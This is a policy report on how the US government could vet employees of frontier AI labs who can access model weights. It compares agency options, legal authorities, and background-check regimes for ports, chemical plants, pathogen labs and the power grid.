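| Tool | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Could it support the NSA's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Government owns, controls or commissions the information | Agencies and those who work for them | Only for research done for the government or based on its secrets |
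| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear data, from its creation | Anyone | No, since cryptography is not nuclear data |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application | The applicant | No |
| Deemed-export rule | Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person | The lab | Partly, for foreign staff |
| Contracts and federal sites | The lab's agreement | The lab and staff on that work | Yes, if the lab agrees |
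| Defense Production Act | National defence needs | Companies that receive an order | Probably not, except for work under the order |
| New statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Whomever Congress names | Possibly, but with serious First Amendment problems |

The NSA's best option is probably a contract that pays the labs to do code-breaking research for it. The results would then be information produced for the government. The NSA could classify them, see them first and require clearances for everyone involved, all within the existing system. But a lab could refuse the contract and continue its own research. Discoveries a lab had already made with its own money would also remain its property unless it gave the government rights to them.

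If the NSA tried to impose clearances without a contract, it would be creating a licence for research, and clearances are poorly suited to that purpose. As Mark and Scher set out, a system that requires permission to speak normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a government that carries the burden of proof. The written criteria for clearances would help with the first requirement, but clearances look weak on the other three because DCSA has a backlog, judges have rarely second-guessed a refusal since *Egan*, and the applicant carries the burden of proof.

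The government could answer that it is regulating conduct, because the rule would apply to people who use powerful AI systems to search for weaknesses, while a mathematician working with pencil and paper could carry on as before. This is a reasonable argument for controlling access to the systems, but a less convincing one for stopping an uncleared colleague from reading a proof that someone has already found. According to the Reuters story in Geo News, the government has often required clearances for sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

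The NSA may not need a way to compel the labs for now, since they have been doing what it asks. The Constitution generally allows officials to persuade a company, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that they may not coerce one into suppressing speech. Whether the NSA's requests crossed that line depends on what its officials told the labs, which is not public. If the labs did not sue, the cryptographers might, since some are already frustrated by the pause, according to Geo News.

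## Which agency could sponsor the vetting?

It is not clear which agency a lab should ask to vet its staff. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the closest fit, because it already arranges clearances for company employees who hold no classified contract. But those clearances are for sharing threat information with the employees, and the programme is small and rather disorganised. Other agencies have more investigators, better records or a better grasp of AI, and most of them also want something from the labs.

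Vetting involves four jobs that different agencies could do: requesting the check, investigating the person, deciding what the findings mean, and telling the company. The agency requesting checks has to know which employees could copy a model's weights. The investigator needs trained staff and access to government files. Whoever decides should have written criteria and some independence from both the lab and the agencies that do business with it. Telling the company can be difficult because a useful warning may come from a secret source.

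### The Homeland Security clearance programme

DHS began its clearance programme for private companies in 2006, according to its privacy assessment, *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure* (2018). The aim was to let people who protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, see classified warnings. Two presidential orders now support the programme. *Executive Order 13549* (2010) governs classified information that federal agencies share with state, local and tribal governments and with companies. *Executive Order 13691* (2015) promotes sharing cybersecurity information with the private sector.

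Congress wrote the programme into law in 2015. A section of the U.S. Code headed *Clearances* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to open the application process to representatives of industry councils, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate."

CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) describes narrower working rules. To qualify, a person must need to know classified information and must either belong to an industry council or association or have a job protecting infrastructure. A federal official has to nominate them, justify the request in writing and get a senior official's approval. Once the request is approved, a DHS security specialist collects the nominee's Social Security number and birth details so that the nominee can fill in the SF-86.

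DHS already splits up the four jobs. In 2018, the nominator requested the clearance, the Office of Personnel Management handled the investigation (DCSA has since taken over that work), and DHS's chief security officer made the decision. The staff who ran the programme never saw the investigation file. The security officer emailed the result to them and to the applicant, and the privacy assessment doesn't mention anyone telling the employer. When DHS refused someone, the programme kept only the person's name, their industry and the date, according to an earlier DHS assessment. This protects applicants' privacy well, but a lab deciding whether to trust an engineer would learn the result only if she chose to share it.

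The programme is also small. In 2023 the department expected about 550 nominations a year, according to DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*. The equivalent of one and a half full-time employees handled them, at a cost of about $300,000 a year, excluding the investigations. If the frontier labs together nominated 1,000 engineers in one year, the caseload would almost triple.

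By July 2024, about 7,800 people held clearances through DHS, 90 per cent of them at the Secret level, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, Public Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2024). That total includes police officers and other state, local and tribal officials, so the number of company employees must be lower. DHS had also identified more than 750 people who no longer needed their clearances.

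The programme was still running in 2026, but agencies disagreed about how to use it. In January, Richard Dejausserand, the DHS official who oversees it, described a "significant disconnect" with the Treasury and Energy departments, according to the National Archives transcript *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee* (2026). Energy had been nominating people without a clear policy on who could make nominations, and the Treasury had asked DHS to pay for clearances without an agreement between the two departments. Dejausserand said the system was not broken, and he planned a thorough review of Executive Order 13549 and a standard process for all agencies.

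By July, DHS had postponed the clearance process to a later phase of that work. The advisory committee had no CISA member and nine vacant seats for non-federal members, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The committee's next meeting is due in January 2027.

A lab's head of security would fit this programme reasonably well. A lab could plausibly claim a place in the information technology sector, one of 16 official infrastructure sectors according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. Joining through an industry council may have become harder in March 2025, when DHS closed the advisory body that supported those councils, as Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reported. The route through a person's job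 duties does not depend on that body.

An engineer who trains models fits much less well. The Secretary could declare the engineer an "appropriate" person, but that would only let her apply for a clearance, and she would still need a reason to see classified information. DHS could create that reason by inviting her to a classified briefing on how foreign agents recruit AI researchers. That might be sensible for a few engineers, but inviting every engineer at a lab would look like a pretext and would conflict with the rule that agencies keep clearance requests to a minimum.

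### How the agencies compare

The table compares the main candidates on everything except money, which is a problem for all of them.

| Agency | Power over lab staff who do no classified work | Investigators and records | Knowledge of AI | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, including CISA | Can clear some of them to receive threat information | Few staff of its own for this; relies on DCSA | Stronger on cyber defence than on AI models | DHS also enforces immigration law |
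| Defense Department, including DCSA | None without a sponsor | Most US background investigations; continuous vetting | Little in DCSA, more elsewhere | Buys AI from labs and has been in a legal battle over it |
| NSA's AI Security Center | No general power | Foreign intelligence | Strong; the NSA tests unreleased models | The NSA wants to restrict some lab research |
| Energy Department | Only at its own sites or on its own projects | Its own clearance system | Strong, through the national laboratories | Works with AI companies on research |
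| FBI | Can investigate suspected crimes | Criminal and counterintelligence files | Some | May want to watch a suspect in secret |
| Commerce Department, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Export licences for foreign staff | Licensing officers | Strong in CAISI | CAISI needs the labs' goodwill |
| Director of National Intelligence | None, but sets the criteria for clearances | Can draw on other agencies' files | Mostly through other agencies | Oversees the NSA and leads the AI task force |

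DHS has the best legal starting point and a working procedure for people outside the contracting system. CISA, which is part of DHS, already works with companies and is not a major buyer of frontier AI. Its main weakness is a lack of capacity. Federal News Network reported workforce cuts and paused partnerships at the agency in 2025, and a programme with one and a half staff could not handle the labs' staff without new funding. DHS also enforces immigration law, so a foreign engineer who told it about her relatives and travel would be giving that information to the department that can deport her. She might reasonably want a guarantee that it would be used only for vetting.

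DCSA is the obvious choice to conduct the background investigations, because no other agency has as many investigators or as much experience with private companies. It would be a poor choice to request them, because it has no special knowledge of which lab jobs are sensitive. It is also busy. At a March 2026 meeting, a representative of the companies that use the clearance system complained that decisions were taking longer and asked DCSA to explain why (National Archives, 2026).

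DCSA also belongs to the Defense Department, which has a large stake in what the labs do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says many people saw the June memorandum's rule on ending contracts as a response to a legal battle between the Pentagon and an AI company. Breaking Defense connected the rule to the administration's allegation that Anthropic had tried to restrict how the government used its AI. A lab in conflict with the Pentagon would have good reason to object if a Defense Department agency decided which of the lab's engineers could be trusted, even though DCSA's investigators may well be unaffected by such disputes.

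The NSA probably knows more than any other candidate about which foreign hackers are after the labs' models. Its AI Security Center, set up in 2023, gives defence contractors free threat intelligence and security testing (Mitch, Malone et al., *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND, 2025). The NSA is therefore a good source of warnings, but it is less suited to vetting Americans because it is mainly a foreign intelligence agency and faces legal limits on collecting information about US citizens.

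The NSA also has the most direct conflict of interest. It has asked labs to pause research on breaking encryption and has drafted rules to control that research. A cryptographer who had argued against the pause might fear that the agency would treat disagreement as a security risk. There is no evidence that the NSA would do this, but the fear alone could make researchers less willing to argue with the agency.

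The Energy Department has run its own clearance system since the early years of the nuclear programme, and the system covers the contractors who operate the national laboratories. The department's scientists use some of the world's largest computers, so they would understand a lab's technical work better than most investigators would. This experience would help under Nevo's plan, in which either Energy or the Defense Department would lead construction of extremely secure AI data centres. The government would own them, companies would help to run them, and only vetted people needed to operate them could enter.

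The Department of Energy would have no similar leverage over a lab that kept its weights in its own data centre. Under the White House memorandum, the department must also develop national-security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, partly in partnership with companies, so it would be vetting the staff of firms whose help it needed.

The FBI's best qualification is its files, which may hold the only government record of an engineer's meeting with a suspected intelligence officer. It also has some experience with private-sector clearances. The National Archives (2023) reported that in 2023 the FBI passed the clearance data it held on company employees to a shared government database.

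But if a check turned up a suspected spy, the lab would want to cut off that person's access to the model at once, while the FBI might prefer to leave them in place for a few months to identify their contacts and build a criminal case. If the FBI were also responsible for telling the lab, it would have a strong reason to stay silent. Another agency should probably sponsor the vetting and ask the FBI to search its files, with a rule on how long the FBI may delay a warning.

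The Commerce Department is the only candidate that can already require a lab to get approval before an employee with no link to a government contract sees controlled technology. This power covers only foreign staff, and the department used it bluntly in its June order on Anthropic. CAISI, which tests AI models for the department, could help decide which roles are sensitive, but it would be less suited to judging the people in them. Its testing relies partly on labs' voluntary cooperation, and labs might be less open with testers who could also cause them to lose a researcher.

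Mitch and colleagues considered the related question of which agency should be the labs' main contact for security. Some had suggested CAISI, but Mitch and colleagues thought CISA or the NSA might be better for work that relied on intelligence. Their interviewees complained that the government already had too many points of contact, which favours having one agency deal with the labs, even if several others do the underlying work.

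The Director of National Intelligence could settle disputes between agencies and write common criteria, so that an engineer who changed labs would be held to the same standard. But the director's office mostly sets policy and coordinates other agencies. It has also had trouble keeping track of the private employees those agencies clear. According to the National Archives, officials met in 2023 to work out why the intelligence agencies could not say how many state, local, tribal and private-sector people they had cleared.

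None of these agencies is known to have money set aside for vetting commercial lab staff. DCSA charges other agencies for the investigations they request, so a sponsor would have to cover that cost. The Treasury's request that DHS pay for its clearances shows that this can cause trouble even in a programme with a few hundred nominations a year. The labs could easily afford to pay, but a federal agency generally needs permission from Congress to keep a fee from a private company. If Congress gave permission, it would also have to ensure that the agency did not come to depend on fees from the companies whose staff it vetted.

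### Three plans, three sets of agencies

Nevo, RAND and the White House each assign the work differently. Nevo would rely on CISA and DCSA for the screening and have CISA and CAISI advise labs on controlling access to the weights. RAND would rely mainly on DCSA.

The White House chose defence, energy and intelligence officials for the vetting partnerships. It left out DHS, although DHS runs the closest existing programme and Nevo's first choice was CISA, which is part of DHS. The most likely explanation is that the memorandum was about agencies that use AI for defence and intelligence. But those agencies also have the strongest interest in buying the labs' models or controlling the labs' discoveries.

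DCSA is the one agency that could have a role in all three plans, since it falls under the Secretary of War, whom the memorandum names. This suggests that choosing the investigator is fairly easy. Choosing who requests the check and who decides the result is harder, and the plans include much less about it. Under RAND's plan for full clearances, for example, no agency is responsible for explaining why an engineer needs one.

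The White House also did not choose a lead agency. It told the agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies "when practicable". A lab could therefore ask the NSA about an engineer while the Department of Energy was checking her for a different project, and get a different answer from each agency.

### From a lab's request to an answer

A sensible division of labour would keep the agencies that buy or restrict AI out of the decision. CISA could receive requests from labs, with CAISI advising on which roles are sensitive. DCSA could investigate, and DHS's chief security officer could decide, as in the existing programme. The table lists the steps for an American engineer about to join the small team that can copy a commercial model's weights.

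| Step | Who does it | Does the legal authority exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a check, with the engineer's written consent | The lab | Yes, within employment and privacy law |
| Confirm that the role is sensitive and sponsor the check | CISA, advised by CAISI | **No.** DHS sponsors people who need classified information |
| Interview her and check her records | DCSA | **No.** RAND expects a tailored investigation to need new authority |
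| Search counterintelligence and criminal files | FBI | **No** general authority for commercial jobs like hers |
| Decide whether she is a risk | DHS's chief security officer | **No.** The existing criteria are for government work and secrets |
| Tell the engineer and the lab | CISA | **Partly.** Her consent could allow it, but DHS has no procedure for telling employers |
| Change her access, or leave it alone | The lab | Yes, within employment law, but nothing obliges it to act |
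| Hear her appeal | A panel outside DHS | **No** |

Suppose DCSA finds that the engineer did not tell the lab about her consulting agreement with a foreign company, and the FBI has a classified report that links the company to an intelligence service. DHS decides that she seems honest but vulnerable to pressure, and recommends that she work with the weights only alongside a colleague until she ends the agreement.

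CISA can tell the engineer about the consulting agreement, which she already knows about, and give her a chance to explain it. It probably cannot tell her about the FBI's report, but it can tell the lab's head of security if DHS has cleared that person through the existing programme. The head of security is not allowed to repeat the secret part to the engineer's manager, but can judge how serious the warning is and make sure the lab does not ignore it. Clearing the few people at each lab who would receive the results is the most useful thing the existing programme could do for vetting.

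The arrangement's obvious weakness is that CISA and the security officer who makes the decisions both belong to DHS, so a Secretary under political pressure could influence both. An outside appeal panel would help, as would publishing how many people from each lab DHS had found to be a risk. The alternative is to create a new agency, as RAND suggests for its name check. That would avoid most of the conflicts of interest, but it would take longer, and the new agency would still need DCSA's investigators and the FBI's files.

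If the engineer were French, the lab could already get an official decision about her, provided that the weights counted as controlled technology. The lab would apply to Commerce for a deemed-export licence, and Commerce would reply after any review by other departments. The government therefore has a legal way to rule on a French engineer's access but not on an American's in the same job. Any new scheme would have to be coordinated with export licensing, or a foreign engineer might pass one agency's check and fail another's.

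A different agency should sponsor vetting for research on breaking encryption. If the government classified a lab's discoveries, the NSA would be the natural agency to request clearances, because it would know best which discoveries were dangerous and who needed to see them. DCSA could still investigate the applicants, and someone outside the NSA could decide whether to clear them. The NSA would then get the secrecy it wants without choosing which cryptographers may work in the field.

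## How are private workers in other industries vetted?

The US government already vets about three million private workers who never see classified information, mostly at ports and in trucking. The usual check is a security threat assessment, in which an agency searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for the person. Passing it gives no access to classified information. Agencies can vet these workers because Congress passed statutes covering them, but no such statute covers an American engineer at a frontier lab.

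The closest parallels to frontier AI labs are ports, chemical plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Agencies set up the checks on workers there mainly to find criminals, terrorists and people in the country illegally. A foreign intelligence service would probably prefer to recruit someone with a clean record, so copying these checks would not be enough.

### Port workers

Congress responded to the September 11 attacks with the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002. Under the Act, anyone who enters a secure area of a port or ship without an escort needs a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, a card linked to the holder's fingerprints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) vets applicants, and the Coast Guard enforces the rules. About 2.3 million people held the card in December 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transportation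 Worker Identification Credential* (2026).

A port crane operator who wants a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) goes to an enrolment centre, gives fingerprints, shows documents proving identity and immigration status, and pays $124. TSA searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, and may also use information from Interpol, according to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *TWIC, HME and TSA*. The card normally lasts five years, and TSA keeps checking the holder's records throughout. The port still decides whether the operator has a reason to enter.

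The regulation, as reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2023), gives TSA four grounds for refusal:

- a disqualifying criminal offence
- the wrong immigration status
- a finding by TSA, from its own analysis, that the applicant is a security threat
- a formal finding that the applicant lacks mental capacity, or commitment to a mental health facility

The third ground is open-ended enough that TSA could perhaps use it against a suspected spy. The criminal ground follows more fixed rules, under which some offences bar a person permanently, while many other felonies disqualify them only for seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison.

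TSA has to explain a refusal and offer a way to challenge it. An applicant can appeal if the record is wrong. If the record is right, the applicant can ask for a waiver by showing that they are no longer a danger. TSA must decide on a waiver within 60 days, unless it has good cause to take longer (TSA, 2022).

The best early figures on these challenges come from Emsellem, Moskowitz and colleagues (2009), in *A Scorecard on the Post-9/11 Port Worker Background Checks*. By mid-2009 at least 1.25 million workers had enrolled and TSA had issued almost 54,000 initial refusals, about 4 per cent. It had granted 22,000 appeals and 2,000 waivers, nearly all the requests it had decided, so at least 44 per cent of the initial refusals were mistaken or unnecessary. Thousands of challenges were still pending. About 13,000 people never challenged the refusal and lost their eligibility, although many of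 them would probably have won.

The main cause was poor data. Police forces reliably reported arrests to the FBI but often not the outcomes, and about half of the FBI's records were incomplete. TSA refused applicants over old arrests, and the applicants had to prove that they had not been convicted. William Truxton, a steamship clerk in Philadelphia, was out of work for five months over charges that had been dropped. His family sold their furniture and received an eviction notice.

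Emsellem and colleagues worked for a workers' advocacy group that had represented many of these applicants. They found that people shut out of the ports waited 69 days on average, but that figure comes from about 450 workers they had helped, who may well have had harder cases than most. The totals for refusals and appeals come from TSA, so they are more reliable.

TSA has become much faster since then. In 2018 it took an average of 26 days to decide an appeal and 47 to decide a waiver, according to DHS's *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value* (2020). TSA approved more than half of recent applicants within two days. But even a 26-day delay could hurt a lab engineer if her colleagues finished training the model without her.

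### Has the port card improved security?

Congress ordered an independent study of the card in 2016. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre that RAND runs for DHS, visited 45 maritime facilities and interviewed nearly 200 people who worked there. It judged the vetting standards generally appropriate. The card was strongest against known or suspected terrorists who needed regular access to a port, and weaker against an attacker who needed to get in only once, perhaps with an escort. The centre also concluded that the card would not detect someone with a "clean" history.

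The researchers could not work out how much security the card added by itself, so they asked how much it would have to add to be worth the money. They did this for a rule that would make more facilities install electronic card readers, at a cost of $37.7 million a year. To justify that cost, the readers would have to prevent one very serious attack every 195 years, or a less serious one every 54 years. The researchers doubted the readers would do so, because terrorists have so rarely attacked ports.

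The same method makes vetting look more worthwhile for labs. At the port fee of $124 a person, vetting 10,000 employees would cost about $1.2 million over five years. If a stolen model cost the country $1 billion, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one theft in about 4,000 years. But this assumes that such checks can prevent a theft at all, and a deeper investigation with interviews would cost far more.

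Inspectors have repeatedly found problems with how TSA runs the checks. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TWIC Background Checks are Not as Reliable as They Could Be* (2016) warned that people with major criminal or immigration offences might be keeping their access to secure areas. Government Executive (2016) reported that the office in charge was more concerned with customer service than with effectiveness and had no authority over the other offices involved.

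The inspector general also thought DHS had ignored several of the independent study's findings. The study had suggested regularly re-examining the vetting standards in light of new research and emerging threats. TSA declined, partly because the standards are set by statute, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Did Not Fully Comply with Requirements* (2021). Foreign intelligence services can change their recruiting methods much faster than Congress can amend a law, so Congress would do better to let an agency set the detailed criteria for labs by regulation.

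The most basic weakness is in how cards are checked at the gate. When TSA cancels a card, it adds the number to a public list, but only facilities that must have electronic readers, at present the cruise terminals, are required to check it. Guards elsewhere can check a card's eight-digit number against a spreadsheet, but GAO was told that they often don't. At one port, a worker whose card had been cancelled used his father's to get in. A change to TSA's server in 2024 made the Coast Guard's handheld readers useless, and its inspectors were still checking cards by eye in May 2026.

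GAO also counted 83 violations of the card rules and 888 lesser deficiencies at about 3,400 facilities between 2019 and 2024. Card rules accounted for 5 per cent of the points on the inspection checklist but 38 per cent of the violations. A lab could avoid much of this trouble because its staff reach model weights through computers, which could check at each login whether the person's approval was still valid.

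### Chemical plants

Chemical plants used a much cheaper check that is no longer available to them. In 2006 Congress told DHS to regulate security at plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. By 2023 the rules covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities out of roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals.

Each high-risk plant had to run four background checks on staff and unescorted visitors who could enter its restricted areas. The company could verify a person's identity, criminal history and right to work, but it could not check for terrorist ties because private companies have no access to the government's watchlist. CISA therefore started the Personnel Surety Program in December 2015 for the riskiest plants and extended it to the rest in 2019.

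A plant could send CISA a worker's name, date of birth and a few other details, which CISA would check against the watchlist for as long as the worker had access. Plants could also rely on a port card or another federal credential. The simplest option was for a guard to look at the worker's badge, although CISA recognised that a guard might not notice a forged or cancelled one. A worker who thought the plant had submitted inaccurate details could ask DHS for redress.

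GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reports that CISA vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or one in 38,000. CISA spent about $500,000 a year for around eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting the plants' own costs. The watchlist includes people whom the government merely suspects, and GAO does not say what the 13 intended. The cost seems reasonable if each match was a terrorist at a chemical plant.

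At that rate, a check of 10,000 lab employees would most likely find nobody. A search of counterintelligence files might well find more people, since foreign states have better reasons to target labs than terrorists do, but no published figures show how many it would find.

The programme's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023, even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. Vetting stopped at the same time. Plants had been submitting about 9,000 names a month, and CISA estimated that within four months plants had decided on access for about 36,000 people without vetting them through the programme.

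The authority had still not been restored in September 2026. CISA officials and all the companies GAO interviewed called the loss of vetting the most serious security problem since the lapse. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but DHS refused, arguing that collecting personal information voluntarily would raise legal, privacy, compliance and resource problems, including how to give workers redress. CISA officials said they had no explicit authority to restart the old programme and had not formally assessed whether their existing powers would allow a voluntary one.

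This is bad news for anyone who hopes that CISA will vet lab staff at the labs' request, because the department turned down a simpler request from an industry it had already served for years. CISA's chemical security staff also fell from 214 to 52 between 2024 and 2025. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposed cutting $40 million and 178 posts because the programme had ended, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

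CISA officials feared that far more than 3,200 plants might join a voluntary programme, which would make its cost hard to predict. This would be less of a worry with AI labs, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and they could tell CISA in advance how many people they wanted checked.

### Scientists who handle pathogens

Scientists who work with anthrax, Ebola virus and other dangerous agents are the closest match to AI lab engineers. They are highly trained, many are foreign, and they handle material small enough to carry out of the building. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 forbids laboratories to give anyone access to these agents until the government approves that person (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*, 2005). The rule applies to universities and companies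 as well as government laboratories, and it covers thousands of people.

Before a microbiologist can apply, her laboratory must register with the government and name her as someone with a legitimate need for access. She then completes a form and has the local police take her fingerprints, usually for a fee. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. They send the result to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, which decides whether to approve her. Approval lasts up to three years.

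FBI (2009) counted 11 grounds for restriction in the law. Several also apply to port workers, such as a serious conviction or unlawful presence in the country. Others cover illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia are not on that list.

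The ground for restricting access that is most relevant to AI labs is in the 2002 Act itself. Officials may limit or deny access to someone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being "an agent of a foreign power". Congress has therefore already allowed the government to vet private researchers for spying without requiring a conviction or giving them clearances. Officials can also limit a suspect's access rather than deny it, which is what Khawam and Schnabel want for foreign staff at labs.

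This ground is still fairly narrow. The Act uses a definition from surveillance law, under which an American is an agent of a foreign power only if she knowingly does certain things for it, such as secretly gathering intelligence in a way that may break US law. An engineer would not qualify if a foreign government had threatened her parents but she had not yet done anything for it. The FBI's search also would not reveal an agent whom no one suspected.

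A scientist who is refused can ask the department concerned to review the decision. The reviewer may consider secret evidence without showing it to her if disclosure could compromise national security or an investigation. After the review, she can go to court. This appeal process is far from ideal, but it is more than most of the think tanks have proposed for lab staff.

In 2005 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI unit had effective management controls and applied a clear standard. This is good evidence that the FBI can run such checks competently. It is harder to establish whether the checks stop people who mean harm, as the case of a scientist at an Army laboratory soon showed.

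### The anthrax letters and the limits of screening

In the autumn of 2001, posted letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The FBI's assessments began after the attack, so they could not have prevented it, but Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after they started. An expert panel later found that he had a long psychiatric history that would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if the Army had known about it. A records check was unlikely to reveal this history, because psychiatric treatment counts against a scientist under the law only after a formal finding of incapacity or a commitment to an institution.

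Some officials responded by considering a national "personnel reliability" programme for pathogen workers, like the one the armed forces use for people who handle nuclear weapons. It could have included psychological evaluation, drug tests and regular reports from supervisors. Supporters could point out that Ivins's colleagues and doctors had seen signs of trouble that were not in any criminal database.

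In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a government advisory panel, recommended against a national programme. It found little evidence that such screening could predict who would misuse a pathogen, and worried that the burden would drive good scientists out of the field. A National Academies committee took a similar view that year. It wanted to keep the FBI's check but expand the appeal so that scientists could explain the circumstances of a disqualifying fact as well as correct errors. Port workers could already do this by requesting a waiver.

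The government settled on a compromise. In July 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous pathogens and concentrate the strictest measures on them. Under rules issued in 2012, institutions that hold those pathogens must assess a scientist's suitability before giving access and keep assessing it afterwards. The FBI still searches the records, while the institution makes the more personal judgements. Scientists, university administrators and the FBI met in April 2013 to discuss the difficulties of putting the new rules into practice (AAAS, APLU, AAU and FBI, 2013).

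The compromise would suit AI labs well, since most of the proposals already reserve the strictest checks for people close to the weights. A manager is also more likely than an FBI analyst to notice that an engineer has started working odd hours or downloading files she doesn't need. But the advisory board's objection applies here too. Nobody has shown that psychological screening can predict which engineers will steal a model, and if a lab used it widely, the loss of talent might outweigh any gain in security.

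### Checks run by companies

Electricity companies vet workers themselves under a rule called CIP-004. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, wrote the rule, and federal regulators' approval made it binding. It applies to people with electronic or unescorted physical access to the more important computer systems that run the grid.

The company must confirm each person's identity, check seven years of criminal history and repeat the process at least every seven years. It writes its own criteria for judging the results and decides who gets access. When someone leaves, the company has 24 hours to remove their ability to enter or log in. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rule, which gives it a reason to comply even when it is short of staff.

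A rule for labs like the one for electricity companies could start sooner than most government vetting because it would need no new FBI programme, though it would need some legal basis to be binding. It would guarantee a minimum standard of vetting at every lab. But it would add little at companies such as Anthropic, which already vet their staff, because an electricity company's check does not include counterintelligence files. The seven years between checks is also a long gap.

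### Would these checks find a foreign agent at a lab?

The table applies the three government checks to people a lab might worry about. The chemical column covers cases where the plant sent the person's details directly to CISA.

| Person | Port card | Chemical-plant check | Pathogen assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant using a stolen identity | Likely, because they must enrol in person | No | Perhaps, from fingerprints |
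| Someone the FBI already suspects of spying | Perhaps, under the open-ended ground | Only if also on the terrorist watchlist | Yes |
| Engineer with a clean record, recruited after hiring | No | No | No |
| Engineer under pressure through relatives abroad | No | No | No |
| Applicant with a recent serious conviction | Yes, though a waiver is possible | Left to the plant's own check | Yes |

The port card's greatest advantage for labs may be the simple requirement to enrol in person. An impostor applying for a remote job would have to appear at an enrolment centre with documents and fingerprints, or send an accomplice, which would be expensive and risky. A lab could impose much the same requirement now by making every new employee with sensitive access come to the office and prove their identity.

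The checks would be most useful against people the government already knows about. Neither Linwei Ding nor Peter Williams is known to have been such a person before his thefts, and a competent foreign intelligence service would try to avoid sending one.

### What Congress would have to add

Congress could pattern a statute for AI labs on the pathogen law. Companies would register models above some level of capability, and the government would have to approve each person before they could have access to the weights. The ground for denying access to agents of a foreign power could stay much as it is. Congress would need a definition of covered models as clear as the list of pathogens, which will be difficult because new models appear every few months, while pathogens change little.

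The largest addition would be questions about matters that databases don't cover, such as the foreign contacts and business interests that Khawam and Schnabel want labs to ask about. The engineer would also have to disclose any attempt to pressure or recruit her, and update her answers when they changed. The statute should make a deliberate lie a crime, as it is on the SF-86, but treat honest disclosure as a reason to help her. An engineer who expects to lose her job for reporting a threat to her parents probably won't report it.

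The agency would need explicit power to use the relevant files. A 1998 law on sharing criminal records lets the FBI release criminal histories for purposes outside criminal justice only where a federal or state law authorises it, and requests must include fingerprints or another approved form of identification. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to give DHS access to criminal histories for its screening work, but only as far as existing law permits. Counterintelligence files would need separate rules on who may search them and what the lab may learn.

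Congress should also require the agency to confirm an old arrest record with the court before refusing someone because of it. TSA left port workers to do this themselves, which seriously harmed some of them. So few people have access to frontier weights that an agency could check each doubtful record by hand.

A lab would have to remove access promptly when an approval ended, and inspectors would need the power to test whether it had done so. Otherwise, a cancelled approval might have as little effect as a cancelled port card. Congress would also need to decide what happens if the statute expires. It could let existing checks continue for a year while members debated renewal. A similar rule would have kept the watchlist checks at chemical plants running until July 2024.

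## What do employment and privacy laws allow?

Congress has not passed a vetting law for AI labs, so a lab that vets its staff today is subject to the same laws as any other employer. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where employers face some of the country's strictest rules. Even so, a California lab can ask candidates about foreign contacts, call their references, monitor its own network and deny people it doubts access to the model weights. The main legal risks come from investigating someone secretly through an outside firm or treating a person's ancestry as evidence against them.

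### Hiring an outside investigator

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer obtains a report on someone, whether or not it concerns credit, from a business that gathers information about people and supplies it to others for a fee. Staff of the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, concluded in 2011 that such businesses include private investigators who collect court records for employers and screening services that check references. A firm that a lab hired to look into candidates' foreign ties would very probably count too.

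GovInfo's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires the lab to tell the candidate about a report in a separate written document, and get her written consent, before ordering it. Before rejecting her because of the report, the lab must give her a copy and a description of her rights. She can then dispute any mistakes with the firm that produced the report.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act goes further than the federal act, which has extra rules for reports based on interviews with people who know the candidate. California's rules cover information about her character or way of life from any source, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023). Under the text on FindLaw, the lab must name the investigating firm and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. It must also let the candidate tick a box to request a copy of the report,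 and send it within three business days of receiving it, even if the report is favourable. If the lab breaks the rules, she can sue for her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

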